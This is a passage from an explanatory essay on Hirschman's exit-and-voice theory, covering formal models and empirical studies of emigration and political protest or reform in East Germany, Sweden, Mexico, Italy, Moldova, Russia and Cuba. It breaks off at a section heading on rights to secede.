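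When leaving is moderately difficult, the option discourages people from organizing, but too few leave to worry the rulers. Many unhappy people stay and keep quiet, so the pressure from protest and the pressure from departures can both be weak at once. If everyone who was unhappy had to either leave or protest, a fall in protest would mean a rise in departures, and the rulers would still feel some pressure.

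Schoppa uses this argument against Warren's confidence in vouchers. A health service loses little when one patient leaves, especially if another takes her place. Most people can reach only a few schools or hospitals, so vouchers may give them a little choice where they had none, which on Schoppa's account would be a change for the worse.

He draws this as a curve that is high at both ends and low in the middle. The curve illustrates his argument and is not based on measurements, and he calls for experiments and observational studies across the whole range of exit costs. The evidence from schools is mixed. The drop in Ohio voting fits his account of voice, but the better test scores in districts facing charter competition suggest that some schools responded even though only a small share of pupils had left.

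### One citizen or a group that must organize

Much of this disagreement comes from leaving out the work of organizing. Clark and colleagues say that their citizen can stand for a group, but they assume that the group has already organized or never had to. In the second imaginary country, for example, 70 people could win reform before exit was guaranteed. Each gets 0.8 by joining a successful protest but would get 1 by staying at home while the others won the reform. If four of them stay at home, the other 66 are too few and the reform fails.

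Gehlbach does include a cost of organizing, and his formula produces something like Schoppa's low middle. With the same numbers as before, citizens whose exit is worth 0.45 organize and win a policy of 0.625. If their exit improves to 0.55, they stop organizing and the policy falls to 0.55. It rises above 0.625 again only when their exit is worth more than 0.625. Although the rulers concede less when exit is worth 0.55 than when it is worth 0.45, the citizens are better off because they no longer bear the cost of organizing.

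Schoppa interprets both models to mean that voice has no power without exit. That is true of Clark and colleagues' model but not of Gehlbach's, in which citizens whose exit is worth nothing to them can still win 0.4 by organizing, because their leaders would lose so much if those citizens left. Gehlbach leaves out the possibility that organizing gets harder as exit gets easier. His *w* is the same whether neighbors have known each other for decades or arrived last month, but Schoppa's argument about social ties implies that it should differ.

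The kind of voice people use also matters. Dowding and John, in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, distinguish complaining privately, voting and acting collectively. A person can complain alone, so a game with one citizen describes private complaints fairly well. The economists' model of airline complaints, for instance, predicted the most voice at mid-range exit costs. Schoppa's argument is about collective action, which may be weakest in that same range.

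Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone organized perfectly. Clark and colleagues assume that the government harmed the citizen deliberately. Hirschman was thinking of decline that managers did not intend and might want to fix. Schoppa likewise points out that rulers often don't know how much their people can bear and may share an interest in finding out. A ruler who wants to keep collecting taxes next year needs to know if farmers are eating their seed corn. Schoppa cites Ahmed and Stasavage, who found that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to judge how much tax people could pay. Voice can be useful to such rulers even when nobody threatens to leave.

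The two sides also use "exit" differently. For Clark and colleagues, it includes voting against the government or withdrawing investments, so people who can't cross the border may still have a credible exit threat. Schoppa accepts that if rulers know everything and share no interests with their people, even an organized group needs some support it can withdraw, by voting or rebelling. A right to leave the country should therefore add the most leverage where people have no other way to withdraw support their rulers need.

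## What did emigration do to dissent in East Germany?

East Germany (the German Democratic Republic) lasted from 1949 to 1990. Leaving was fairly easy at first, then nearly impossible, then possible for people the government picked, and finally easy again. The same communist party, the SED, ruled until the last months, so researchers can study how dissent changed as leaving became harder or easier.

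### The seesaw

In his 1978 article on exit and the state, Hirschman mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives. Later writers call this the seesaw, because one goes up as the other goes down.

His main evidence came from the nineteenth century, when millions of Europeans sailed to America. He wrote that their ships carried "many actual or potential anarchists and socialists, reformers and revolutionaries". He also cited research showing that in Italy before the First World War, the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher.

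In the same article, Hirschman also suggested, more hopefully, that emigration may have made reform easier even as it reduced militant protest. Many of the countries that people were leaving gave more of their citizens the vote in those years, and rulers may have found this safer once some of the most discontented had gone. He offered this as speculation and admitted that most people would find it farfetched.

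### The open border and the Wall

In its first few years, East Germany lost about 250,000 people a year to West Germany, most of them young and well educated. The government made leaving illegal in 1952 and closed the land border, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin. In August 1961 it built the Berlin Wall, and departures fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year.

In Clark and colleagues' game, rulers who needed their workers as badly as East Germany's did would have given way. But East Germany's rulers could also make leaving much harder, an option the game leaves out. Hirschman compared them with the leaders of Ireland, which in the late 1950s was losing about 15 of every 1,000 residents each year. Irish politicians responded in 1958 with an economic plan meant to persuade people to stay. Emigration then fell, though the British economy was also in trouble and may have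 attracted fewer Irish people. Guaranteed exit would have prohibited East Germany's restrictions on leaving, but it would not have ensured that the government adopted a plan like Ireland's.

East Germany's largest uprising before 1989 took place in June 1953, when people could still leave through Berlin. The decades after the Wall went up in 1961 were mostly quiet, although there should have been more protest if blocking exit always strengthened voice. That expectation assumes that people who can't leave are able to speak, but the rulers had also made protest dangerous, and many East Germans kept their political opinions to themselves.

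### How exit visas exposed opponents

After 1961, East Germans who wanted to leave legally had to apply for an exit visa. Until 1983, the government mostly gave visas to people it saw as a burden, such as pensioners and the disabled. Officials usually rejected a first application to find out how determined the applicant was. They showed applicants reports of dismal living conditions in West Germany and letters from refugees who begged to come back. Applicants and their relatives could lose their jobs or university places.

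Only people who badly wanted to leave would put up with this, which made the applications useful to the Stasi, the secret police. The Stasi already knew who the open dissidents were. It had more trouble finding people who stayed quiet in normal times but might join a protest once they saw a crowd. Such people identified themselves when they kept applying to leave. Economists call this screening, which means using a process so unpleasant that only people with a hidden characteristic, here strong discontent, will go through with it. The government could then let the most determined leave and pressure the others to stay quiet.

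In *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (2023), Michel, Miller and Peters tested whether officials chose people in this way, using a random sample of more than 500 application files (over 20,000 pages). Applicants who had actively opposed the regime were more likely to get permission to leave, but the authorities were also more likely to watch or imprison them first. Officials were more willing to release pensioners than professionals. Many earlier researchers had observed only that emigrants included many opponents, which could mean that opponents were keener to go. Michel and colleagues also had the rejected applications, so they could see which applicants the government preferred to let go.

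In Hirschman's account of the drain effect, the most demanding members decide to leave, but in East Germany the rulers helped choose who left. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, quotes a poem in which Bertolt Brecht asks whether the government might find it simpler to dissolve the people and elect another. Selective emigration let the rulers change the makeup of the population a little each year.

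The drawback of letting troublesome citizens leave was that it rewarded opposition. People applying to emigrate quit their jobs, stayed away from elections, tied white ribbons to their car antennas or repeatedly broke the law to convince officials that they would be less trouble abroad. The harsh treatment of applicants discouraged others from copying them only as long as few people believed they would eventually get out.

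### The emigration wave of 1984

In 1983 the government had to let more people leave. Western lenders had cut off credit to the communist countries, and East Germany was close to bankruptcy. West Germany offered two loans of a billion marks each, on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, pressed East Germany to accept human-rights commitments as part of the same negotiations. That September, the government announced that anybody with family abroad could apply to leave.

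East Germans interpreted "family" broadly and cited even very distant relatives. First-time applications to emigrate rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Emigration rose from about 32,800 a year to 74,000 in 1984 and 56,900 in 1985, so about 65,200 more people left in those two years than would have left at the earlier rate. Two in five emigrants were pensioners in the first half of 1983, but a year later three quarters were of working age. Officials hoped to satisfy the demand for emigration permanently and to get rid of "enemies, criminal elements, and other incorrigibles".

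The political scientist Hans Lueders used the government's crime records to test whether they succeeded. The records cover eight of the years between 1976 and 1989 and list each crime's type and the county that prosecuted it. About a fifth of the crimes were political, a category that included slandering the state, refusing to work and trying to cross the border illegally.

The share of people who left in 1984 varied widely, from under 0.05 percent in some rural counties to over 1 percent in cities such as Dresden and Rostock. Lueders divided the counties into a high-emigration half and a low-emigration half, then used a difference-in-differences design, as Cook and colleagues did for school elections in Ohio. In its simplest form, the estimate is

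$$(H_{\text{after}}-H_{\text{before}})-(L_{\text{after}}-L_{\text{before}})$$

where *H* and *L* are the average amounts of crime in high- and low-emigration counties. Suppose border crimes rose from 10 to 35 per county in the first group and from 10 to 15 in the second. The estimate would be 20 rather than 25, because the other counties suggest that 5 of the extra crimes would have happened anyway. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the emigration wave. Lueders found that ordinary crime and border crime had followed similar paths in both groups before 1984, which makes the assumption more believable.

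| Type of crime | Change linked to high emigration, all later years | Change in 1985 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crime | −9.2% | −5.7% |
| All political crime | +43% | not estimated separately |
| Illegal border crossing | more than +200% | about −15% |
| Other political crime | no clear change | −12.7% |

In 1985 emigration seemed to be working as a safety valve, since every type of crime in the table fell more where more people had left. By 1987 border crime had risen sharply in those places, and that increase accounts for the whole rise in political crime.

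Lueders gives two reasons for the reversal. People who had left could help friends and relatives follow, and those still at home had seen which kinds of behavior persuaded officials to grant a visa. An internal government report cited in Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) estimated that each permitted exit usually produced one or two new applicants. At that rate, officials could never satisfy the demand by granting visas.

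The fall in ordinary crime is less certain than the rise in border crime. The fall disappears when Lueders measures crime per resident, so it may partly reflect a smaller population, but the rise remains. Stricter policing seems unlikely to explain the rise, because the number of Stasi officers working on border matters hardly changed. Successful escapes also rose, from about 3,450 a year to 5,550 by West German figures, and stricter policing alone should have reduced them.

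### Was this voice or more demand for exit?

A person who tries to slip across the border is trying to leave, and makes no demand that the government change anything. But Lueders suggests that some people learned to use border crimes to show officials how determined they were. He also found that petitions about exit visas rose by about 51 percent in high-emigration counties, and petitions count as voice under Hirschman's broad definition.

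Hirschman cites the historian Rebecca Scott's phrase for this, "voice in pursuit of exit". Scott was describing slaves in Cuba after an 1880 law gave slave owners certain duties. Some slaves won their freedom by bringing charges against owners who broke the law, instead of running away.

Internal reform, by contrast, requires people to demand changes that they will live under themselves. The closest measure of this in Lueders's records is political crime unrelated to the border, which showed no lasting change. The measure is crude because careful reformers would have tried to avoid arrest. Still, his evidence suggests that more people wanted to leave and gives little sign that more wanted to stay and change the country.

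*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, a paper on the same reform, examines protest directly and concludes that the emigration wave reduced participation in the 1989 revolution. It uses causal mediation analysis to separate the part of this effect that worked through new demand for exit from the part that didn't. The new demand brought some people onto the streets, which offset part of the loss. This breakdown is less secure than the overall result because it assumes that nothing unmeasured influenced both the demand for exit and protest, and local anger at the government could easily have influenced both.

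The 1984 wave therefore looks like a drain effect that lasted about five years. The government faced less protest, but also a growing number of people who wanted to leave and were learning to make trouble until it let them go.

### How exit and voice rose together in 1989

In 1989 East Germans began leaving without their government's permission. Hungary's reformist communist leaders removed their border controls, and East Germans who travelled there could continue to the West. Large demonstrations began in East Germany soon afterwards. In Leipzig, people protested on thirteen consecutive Mondays from September 25, and according to Lohmann the largest crowd, on November 6, exceeded 300,000. The Berlin Wall fell three days later.

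Detlef Pollack, a University of Leipzig sociologist who had seen the protests at close range, pointed out that these events did not fit the seesaw pattern, in which more exit means less voice. In his 1993 article, Hirschman agreed that flight and protest had worked together to bring down the regime, though people had earlier experienced them mainly as alternatives.

Protesters who wanted to leave shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". In early September a Berlin newspaper reported that the two groups had marched separately at a demonstration in Leipzig. When Hirschman interviewed activists there in 1992, some said "We're staying here" had meant "we're staying even though we don't like it", and others said it had meant "you won't get rid of us".

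That second meaning makes sense under a government that had spent years getting rid of its critics. The leverage effect usually comes from a threat to leave, but these protesters were threatening to stay. Their threat put pressure on the rulers partly because so many others were leaving. The rulers could no longer claim that most people were content, and they could not end the protests by letting a few more critics emigrate.

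The exodus also helped people who were afraid to protest alone. Pfaff argues that it provided a focal point, something so widely noticed that people could act together without planning it. Open planning was dangerous because the Stasi watched for it. Pfaff therefore thinks that protest against such a tightly controlled regime needs a trigger from outside the political system. He compares East Germany with Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and China to support this.

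The 1984 emigrants had provided no such focal point. A Protestant bishop whom Hirschman quotes lamented that they left "secretly, softly, and silently". The government had also chosen who could go, so it removed many likely protesters while few others noticed. In 1989 it did not choose who left, and everybody could see them going. These differences may explain why the 1984 departures reduced protest and the 1989 departures set it off.

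### When too many people leave

In a 2003 article that preceded his book, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across East German counties. They argued that departures encourage protest by showing others how widespread discontent is, but also hinder it by leaving gaps in the networks of friends and colleagues through which people join in. They found that protest was greater where emigration was higher, but only up to a point, after which more emigration went with less protest.

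An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 2 percent of a town's adults would be willing to protest if nobody had left, and every 1 percent of the population that leaves makes another 3 percent willing. Suppose also that willing people protest only if somebody they know brings them along, and that every 1 percent that leaves breaks 12 percent of the town's original connections. If 4 percent leave, 14 percent of those remaining are willing and about half of them still have a connection, so about 7 percent protest. If 7 percent leave, 23 percent are willing but only 16 percent of them have a connection, so fewer than 4 percent protest. Departures break this many connections only if the people who leave are unusually well connected.

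Schoppa's curve has the opposite shape, with voice weakest in the middle. But Schoppa relates voice to how hard it is to leave, while Pfaff and Kim relate it to how many people had already left, so both could be right about the same country.

A comparison of counties can't show whether the protesters themselves were thinking of leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Collective Action*, Opp instead used a survey of individuals, in which 1,153 people in Leipzig and a rural part of Saxony were interviewed three times between 2000 and 2003. Their plans to move and their participation in protest were almost unrelated, with correlations between about −0.01 and 0.10. People were more likely to plan a move if they were unhappy with their housing, and more likely to protest if their friends and family expected them to be politically active.

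If exit and voice work like a seesaw, people who intend to leave should protest less. Opp found no sign of this, but East Germany no longer existed by the time of his study. His respondents could move anywhere in a democratic country without losing their political rights, and fewer than 2 percent firmly planned to move in the next year.

### People who were kept from leaving

Departure figures leave out everyone who tried to leave and failed. Horz and Marbach (2020), in *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, studied people the East German authorities had imprisoned for trying to cross the border illegally. They used archives to reconstruct the government's secret prisoner database and found that arrests rose as economic opportunities in West Germany improved. To separate this from other changes over time, they used differences between occupations in how much opportunities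 had improved.

*Economic Disparities, Emigration, and Authoritarian Repression*, an earlier version of the research by Horz and Marbach, uses a game-theoretic model to explain the increase. In the model, better opportunities abroad lead more people to attempt escape, and the regime responds with harsher repression. This reverses the result of Clark and colleagues' game, because an East German with somewhere better to go was more likely to be imprisoned than to win concessions. Attractive alternatives give people leverage only if the government can't stop them from leaving.

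Imprisoning people may have created more opposition later. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, found that protests began significantly earlier in counties with high levels of political imprisonment. Dissatisfied places might have had more prisoners and earlier protests anyway, so the study accounted for how many suspected dissidents the Stasi was watching intensively in each county. But it covered political prisoners in general, many of whom had not been trying to leave.

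### What was peculiar about East Germany

East Germans had no guaranteed right to leave, but West German law already treated them as citizens, so they were guaranteed entry to West Germany. They spoke the language and might well have family there, since at least three million people had moved from East to West between 1945 and 1961. Most people who leave a state have to find another that will take them, so even those with a right to leave may have no guarantee of entry elsewhere.

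East Germans also never had a secure right to leave while the regime was in control. In the 1980s the government decided who could go, and in 1989 people escaped through a gap it had failed to close. The case shows what happened under selective emigration and during a sudden exodus, but a right everyone had known about for decades might have worked differently. For instance, people would not have needed to make trouble to get a visa, and a steady flow of departures might not have shocked anyone into protest.

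Reform was especially risky for East Germany's rulers because the nation was divided. Poland could give up communism and remain a distinct country, but a democratic East Germany would have had little to distinguish it from the larger and richer West Germany. Hirschman called East Germany's disappearance "the ultimate penalty for the long suppression of exit and voice". That implies the country might have survived if its rulers had allowed more of both, but free exit might have ended it sooner.

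Many of the opposition activists who stayed had hoped to build a better East Germany. In early 1990 people were still leaving in large numbers, and the authorities moved the first free parliamentary election forward from May to March. A conservative coalition that promised rapid unification won, and the alliance of opposition groups did badly. Pfaff calls reunification a "collective exit from socialism". The exodus had helped the protesters defeat their rulers, but most voters then preferred joining West Germany to reforming East Germany.

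The regime had also lost the support of the Soviet Union, whose troops had crushed the 1953 uprising but stayed in their barracks in 1989. Without that change, Hungary might not have opened its border and the Leipzig protesters might have faced tanks, so it is hard to separate the effect of the departures from that of Soviet restraint. The communist governments of Poland and Czechoslovakia also lost power in 1989, though far fewer people had left those countries.

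## Do places that lose many emigrants reform less?

Sweden in the late nineteenth century came closer to guaranteed exit than East Germany did. About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, a quarter of the average population. Most went to the United States, which admitted Europeans freely. Landowners worried about losing their laborers, and politicians kept proposing limits on emigration, but Sweden never adopted any. In the same decades, the country developed strong trade unions and a Social Democratic party and gained universal suffrage.

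In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), Karadja and Prawitz compared Swedish municipalities and concluded that those that lost more people became more politically active and spent more on welfare. The figures below come from their 2018 working paper.

### Frost and distance from the ports

Simply comparing places with high and low emigration could mislead. People may flee badly governed places, which would make emigration seem to harm local politics, or powerful landlords may stop people from leaving, which would make it seem to help. Karadja and Prawitz therefore needed what economists call an instrument, in this case something that pushed people to leave for reasons unrelated to local politics.

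"Exit, Voice, and Political Change," a study of Swedish emigration to the United States, uses frost and distance to ports to explain why some places lost more people than others. Frosts in the growing season ruined harvests across Sweden between 1864 and 1867, and May 1867 was the coldest May on record. Emigration then rose sharply, and nearly 1 percent of the population left in 1869 alone. Leaving was cheaper for families near Gothenburg or Malmö, the two ports that handled over 95 percent of emigrants. Early emigrants sent home letters and prepaid tickets, and up to half of later travelers used these tickets. Places that lost many people in the 1860s were therefore still losing many people decades later.

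Karadja and Prawitz counted a frost shock whenever a growing-season month had far more freezing days than usual (over one standard deviation above the local average). Their instrument for municipality *m* is

$$Z_m = \text{frost shocks}_m \times (-\log \text{distance to port}_m)$$

They also controlled for frost and for distance separately, so the estimate would not be biased if frost made a place poorer or a nearby port exposed it to new ideas. But the method assumes that being near a port changed the effects of frost only by making emigration easier.

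A rise of one standard deviation in *Z* went with 14 percent more emigration. If it also went with labor movement membership that was 0.3 percentage points higher, each extra 1 percent of emigration would raise membership by about 0.02 points (0.3 divided by 14).

| Outcome | Increase in emigration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Membership in unions and the Social Democratic party, 1900–1920 | Doubling | +2.3 percentage points |
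| Participation in the 1909 general strike | 10% | +0.32 points |
| Vote for left-wing parties, 1911–1921 | 10% | +1.2 points (average 24%) |
| Turnout, 1911–1921 | 10% | +0.8 points (average 60%) |
| Local welfare spending per person, 1919 | Doubling | +1.1 kronor (about 40% of the average) |
| Small municipalities choosing an elected council over town meetings, 1919 | Doubling | +4.7 points |

Most of these outcomes measure voice. The last two are closer to reform, and welfare spending is the more interesting because it was already higher in high-emigration places in 1918, when municipal elections still gave rich voters up to 40 times the weight of others. Local elites may therefore have made concessions before ordinary people could outvote them. Karadja and Prawitz favor this interpretation but can't rule out others.

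Some of the effects are surprisingly large. If the estimate for left-wing voting holds for bigger changes, doubling emigration would add 8 or 9 percentage points to an average left-wing vote share of 24 percent. Karadja and Prawitz found a clear effect on labor movement membership only from 1900, three decades after mass emigration began. They found no clear effect in 1890 or 1895, when the movement was still tiny.

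### The dispute over the Swedish result

Per Pettersson-Lidbom, an economist at Stockholm University whose own research supplied the data on welfare spending, thinks the result is wrong. In a 2020 draft, he argued that about 30 percent of Swedish emigrants were missing from the data and that the controls for frost and for differences between weather stations were inadequate. In a later version, *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), he added that Karadja and Prawitz should have controlled for migration within Sweden and that the instrument predicts emigration too weakly to be useful. He says correcting any one of these problems makes the relationship between emigration and politics disappear. The abstract of the published comment, in Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), lists three things that overturn the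 results: the choice of controls, valid cluster-robust inference and a better measure of emigration.

The roughly 2,400 municipalities shared only 32 weather stations, so the analysis needs cluster-robust inference. Neighboring places assigned to the same station have the same recorded frost, and a researcher who counted them as separate tests would be far too confident in the results. Karadja and Prawitz accounted for this by grouping municipalities by station. They also tried grouping them by county, allowing for correlation over distances of up to 200 kilometers, and using a method designed for small numbers of groups. Most results held, though the one about elected councils became less precise. The two sides therefore disagree about which corrections are adequate.

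The complaint about missing emigrants seems less damaging. Karadja and Prawitz used church records or passenger lists, whichever gave the higher count each year. Their data still contain only 1.1 million people, so some are clearly missing. But the link between the instrument and union membership doesn't depend on how anyone counts emigrants. A bad count would distort the size of the estimated effect, and a better one might show that frost near ports had little to do with emigration. Neither would explain why the labor movement was stronger in those places.

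Migration within Sweden is a harder problem. Karadja and Prawitz found that high-emigration places sent fewer people to other parts of Sweden, and they treat this as a result of emigration. If frost affected internal moves directly, the instrument would reflect both internal migration and emigration. But a laborer leaves his village whether he moves to Gothenburg or New York, so both moves count as exit.

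In *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, Karadja and Prawitz (2020) answered Pettersson-Lidbom's 2020 draft, so their reply doesn't settle the objections he added later. They said that his reasoning about measurement error contradicted his own test, and that two further tests showed no such bias. They also objected to his control for each weather station, which removes much of the variation the method needs. They thought the estimates were more likely to have lost statistical significance because too little variation remained to detect an effect than because the true effect was zero. They reported that their results held up under more flexible controls for frost.

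The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote about the quarrel in *This one pushes all my buttons* (2021). He listed weather instruments and measurement error among the things that bothered him, but said he didn't have the energy to look into the details.

The Swedish study covers 2,400 municipalities but relies on so few weather stations that it is weaker evidence for the leverage effect than its sample size would imply. Pettersson-Lidbom found no relationship, so his conclusion doesn't support the drain effect either.

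### Why emigration might have helped Swedish workers

If the Swedish result is right, the most likely explanation is that the option to emigrate made it safer to join a union. Employers could fire, evict and blacklist members. In the town of Ljusne, the main employer owned all the buildings and banned union and political organizing. After a clash with the local Social Democrats in 1906, he fired their leaders and had the police threaten others with eviction. More than a hundred workers left for America, where many people from the town had already gone. National newspapers covered the story, which badly damaged the employer's reputation.

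Unions in Stockholm encouraged emigration by running English classes and helping members leave, and the main Social Democratic newspaper reported on jobs in America. In the formal models of leverage, protesters win concessions. The Ljusne workers did not, but they could emigrate when they lost, which gave them a different reason to risk protesting.

Karadja and Prawitz also found that wages for unskilled farm workers grew faster in counties with more emigration. This is consistent with workers having more bargaining power, though wages can also rise because workers are scarce. National politicians seem to have been under pressure as well. A public commission on how to end mass emigration published 21 volumes in 1913 and recommended improving conditions for ordinary people instead of restricting their departure.

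Other explanations have less support. Emigrants were younger than other Swedes but otherwise similar, so the places they left may not have lost an unusual number of activists. Karadja and Prawitz also checked whether the people who left were the ones least interested in unions. Even if none of the emigrants would have joined, the labor movement was still stronger where more had left. Fewer people moved from these places to elsewhere in Sweden and women had more children, so by 1890 their populations were not significantly smaller, and unions that lost members could recruit new ones.

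Money from America was probably too little to explain much, since it came to less than 1 percent of national income. American ideas don't seem to have mattered much either. Free churches and temperance lodges had strong American connections, but emigration did not raise their membership.

Using the same instrument, Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz (2022) found in *Mass Migration and Technological Change* that places with high emigration had more patents and used more machinery and other capital in farming and industry. They interpret this as a sign that employers also responded to emigration by looking for ways to save labor. Employers who succeed depend less on their workers, so the leverage workers get from emigration may shrink over time.

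### Land reform in Mexico

The political scientist Emily Sellars found nearly the opposite in Mexico. After the Mexican Revolution, villages could petition the government for land from large estates. Petitioners risked attack by landowners and could wait a long time for a decision. Meanwhile, many villagers were leaving for the United States, until the 1929 stock market crash cut off most of that route.

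Sellars (2016) compared the progress of land reform in high- and low-emigration areas before and after the 1929 crash, accounting for lasting differences between areas such as soil quality. Before 1929 reform lagged where emigration was high, and after 1930 the pattern reversed. Her later book, which she summarizes for the University of Oxford, extends the research to Mexico between 1917 and 2000 and El Salvador between the 1960s and 1980s. There too, when migration became harder, people organized more, and land transfers increased.

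Sellars gives two reasons why the option to emigrate can weaken campaigns for reform. People who can leave have an alternative to reform, so they are less willing to take risks for it. The possibility of leaving also makes everyone, including people who cannot leave, less confident that a campaign will succeed.

Suppose families in a village can petition for land. The land would be worth 10 to each family that joins a successful petition, and the danger and lost time of joining amount to a loss of 4, so a family joins if it thinks the chance of success is above 40 percent. If everyone expects their neighbors to stay, they might put the chance at 50 percent and all join. If a few families with relatives in Texas are known to be thinking of going north, the others might lower their estimate to 35 percent. Then nobody joins, even if those few families never leave.

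But the crash also sent many emigrants back to Mexico, and high-emigration areas presumably received the most. These returnees would have needed land and might have learned something about organizing, so some of the reform after 1930 could have come from their return rather than from others being unable to leave. When someone at a seminar asked about deportations from the United States, Sellars answered that her theory mainly concerned departure and that the effect of return depended on the community people came back to (Frim-Abrams 2024, *Seminar Summary*).

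The sociologist Andrews (2019) studied rural Mexico in the 1990s and early 2000s, and argues that emigration often helped bring about political change there. By then the United States was shutting migrants out, and new parties were competing for power in Mexico. Villagers had more political options than in the 1920s, so her account and Sellars's account of the 1920s may both be right.

Much of the contrast with Sweden may come from what the people in power stood to lose. Emigration took away workers whom Swedish employers needed. Mexican landowners needed workers too, but keeping their estates was more urgent, so those facing a petition might have welcomed the petitioners' departure. According to Frim-Abrams, Sellars told the seminar that landowners could either repress peasants who organized or encourage them to emigrate.

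The rewards of protest also differed. A Swedish union member who lost his job could take his skills to Minnesota, while a Mexican villager who left before the government decided on a petition might get nothing for the risks he had taken. Easy exit makes it safer to start a protest, but it also gives people a reason not to join one whose rewards go only to those who stay until the end.

### Young Italians after 2008

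Italy after 2008 is a better test of what happens when a democracy loses young people with other options. Anelli and Peri (2017), in *Does emigration delay political change?*, studied Italian municipalities during the Great Recession. They predicted each municipality's emigration from economic conditions abroad and from where its earlier emigrants had settled. For example, if Germany has plenty of jobs and Spain has few, a town whose earlier emigrants went to Germany should lose more people than a similar town whose emigrants went to Spain, for reasons unrelated to how either town is governed.

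In Italian municipalities where more people left, the share of local politicians who were young, college-educated or female grew more slowly. Italian local politicians were on average becoming younger and better educated during this period, according to Bocconi University's account of the research. Where more people left, fewer people also took part in politics, parties opposed to the status quo won a smaller share of the vote, and the authorities were more likely to dismiss the municipal council.

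The pattern looks like selection, because a town that loses young graduates has fewer of them to elect. But some of it may come from how it is measured. For example, if emigrants stay on the electoral roll, turnout falls even when everyone still in town votes as before. Slower change in who sits on the council also doesn't necessarily mean worse government, although the dismissed councils suggest that something was going wrong.

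The Italian study covers a few years, and the Swedish one covers half a century. Emigration could weaken reform at first and strengthen it later, because a town can lose would-be councillors as soon as they leave, while unions, wages and employers' habits take longer to change. In that case, neither study would show the whole pattern.

### Ideas, money and voice from abroad

Emigrants can also influence politics at home after they leave. Moldova, a small former Soviet republic, is useful for studying this because some of its emigrants went to western Europe and others to Russia. Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy*, compared the two groups' home communities. They concluded that the emigration wave helped bring down Moldova's Communist government, probably because emigrants in western Europe passed on information and political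 ideas. If departures alone had mattered, the emigrants' destination would have made little difference.

Karadja and Prawitz cite several other studies in which migration to more democratic countries was followed by more democracy or political participation at home. They did not find American influence in Sweden, which is unusual among these studies. They also note that research on the money emigrants send home has found both good and bad effects on government. This money can free a family from depending on a local boss for favors. It can also pay for a private doctor, which gives the family less reason to care about the state of the public clinic.

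Russia since February 2022 shows how hard it can be to use voice from abroad. Hundreds of thousands of Russians left after the invasion of Ukraine, many because they opposed the war, and more left when the government began calling up reservists that September. Some kept campaigning. On March 17, 2024, the last day of the presidential election, Russians in many foreign cities lined up at their embassies at noon to protest against Vladimir Putin, who officially won with about 87 percent of the vote.

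Emigrants can no longer threaten to leave, but they can still publish what newspapers at home won't print, send money and lobby foreign governments. Whether this leads to reform probably depends on whether people at home can act on what they learn. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Mexican emigrants in the United States helped end the long rule of the Institutional Revolutionary Party. Voters could remove that party and Moldova's Communists in elections, but Putin's opponents had no chance to vote him out in 2024.

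According to the Cato Institute's paper, Fidel and Raúl Castro sometimes relaxed Cuba's emigration rules to relieve political pressure, which may have strengthened their regime. The most famous case was the 1980 boatlift from the port of Mariel.

Something similar may have happened after July 11, 2021, when Cubans held their largest street protests in decades. The government imprisoned hundreds of people. That November, Nicaragua, an ally, stopped requiring visas for Cubans, so they could fly there and continue overland to the United States. American border officials recorded more than 200,000 encounters with Cubans in the year to September 2022, compared with the roughly 125,000 people who left through Mariel.

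This sequence is consistent with a safety valve, but Cuba was also in a deep economic crisis, so many people would have wanted to leave even if nobody had protested. Repression is another obvious reason why protests of that size did not immediately return. Dissent continued despite the departures, and in March 2024 crowds in Santiago de Cuba and elsewhere protested power cuts and food shortages.

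### What decides the direction?

| Study | Setting | Design | Direction of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karadja and Prawitz | Sweden, 1867–1920 | Frost combined with distance to ports | More voice and more reform | Only 32 weather stations |
| Pettersson-Lidbom | Sweden, same data revisited | Different controls, inference and emigration measure | None | May leave too little variation to detect an effect |
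| Sellars | Mexico, before and after 1929 | High- and low-emigration areas compared over time | Less land reform while exit was easy | The crash also sent emigrants home |
| Andrews | Rural Mexico, 1990s and early 2000s | Qualitative research | More political change | Mexican politics was opening up at the same time |
| Anelli and Peri | Italy after 2008 | Foreign economies combined with older migrant networks | Less participation and slower renewal | Short period; renewal is not the same as reform |
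| Barsbai and colleagues | Moldova, from the late 1990s | Emigration to western Europe compared with emigration to Russia | More votes against the Communists | Hard to separate ideas from money |

Reform seems to depend most on whether the people in charge need those who might leave. Emigration is most likely to bring reform when they do, as Swedish employers did, and least likely when they would like to be rid of them. Like Clark and colleagues, Karadja and Prawitz expect rulers who live off natural resources to respond less. This explanation fits Sweden and Mexico well, but it is easy to find one that fits two countries after seeing the results. None of these studies measured that need directly and showed that the effect of emigration changed with it.

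The effect of emigration on reform also depends on how long a campaign takes and whether newcomers can replace the people who leave. Swedish unions could keep recruiting for decades, while in Mexico the same neighbors had to keep cooperating until the government decided on their petition. In Moldova, the effect also depended on where emigrants went.

None of these studies tests a change in the legal right to leave. Swedes were already free to go, and Mexicans lost the chance because the American economy collapsed. In both cases, how feasible emigration was depended mostly on conditions in the United States.

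## What happens when an organization's rules guarantee exit in advance?

Swedish emigrants could leave because no law stopped them, but Sweden's parliament could have passed one that did. Some organizations come closer to guaranteeing exit by writing it into their founding rules. The constitutions of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Sudan allowed regions to secede, the European Union's treaties let member countries withdraw, and some clubs that run on software automatically pay departing members their share of the club's money. But when a region or country leaves, it takes along people who wanted to stay.

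### Would a right to secede encourage threats?

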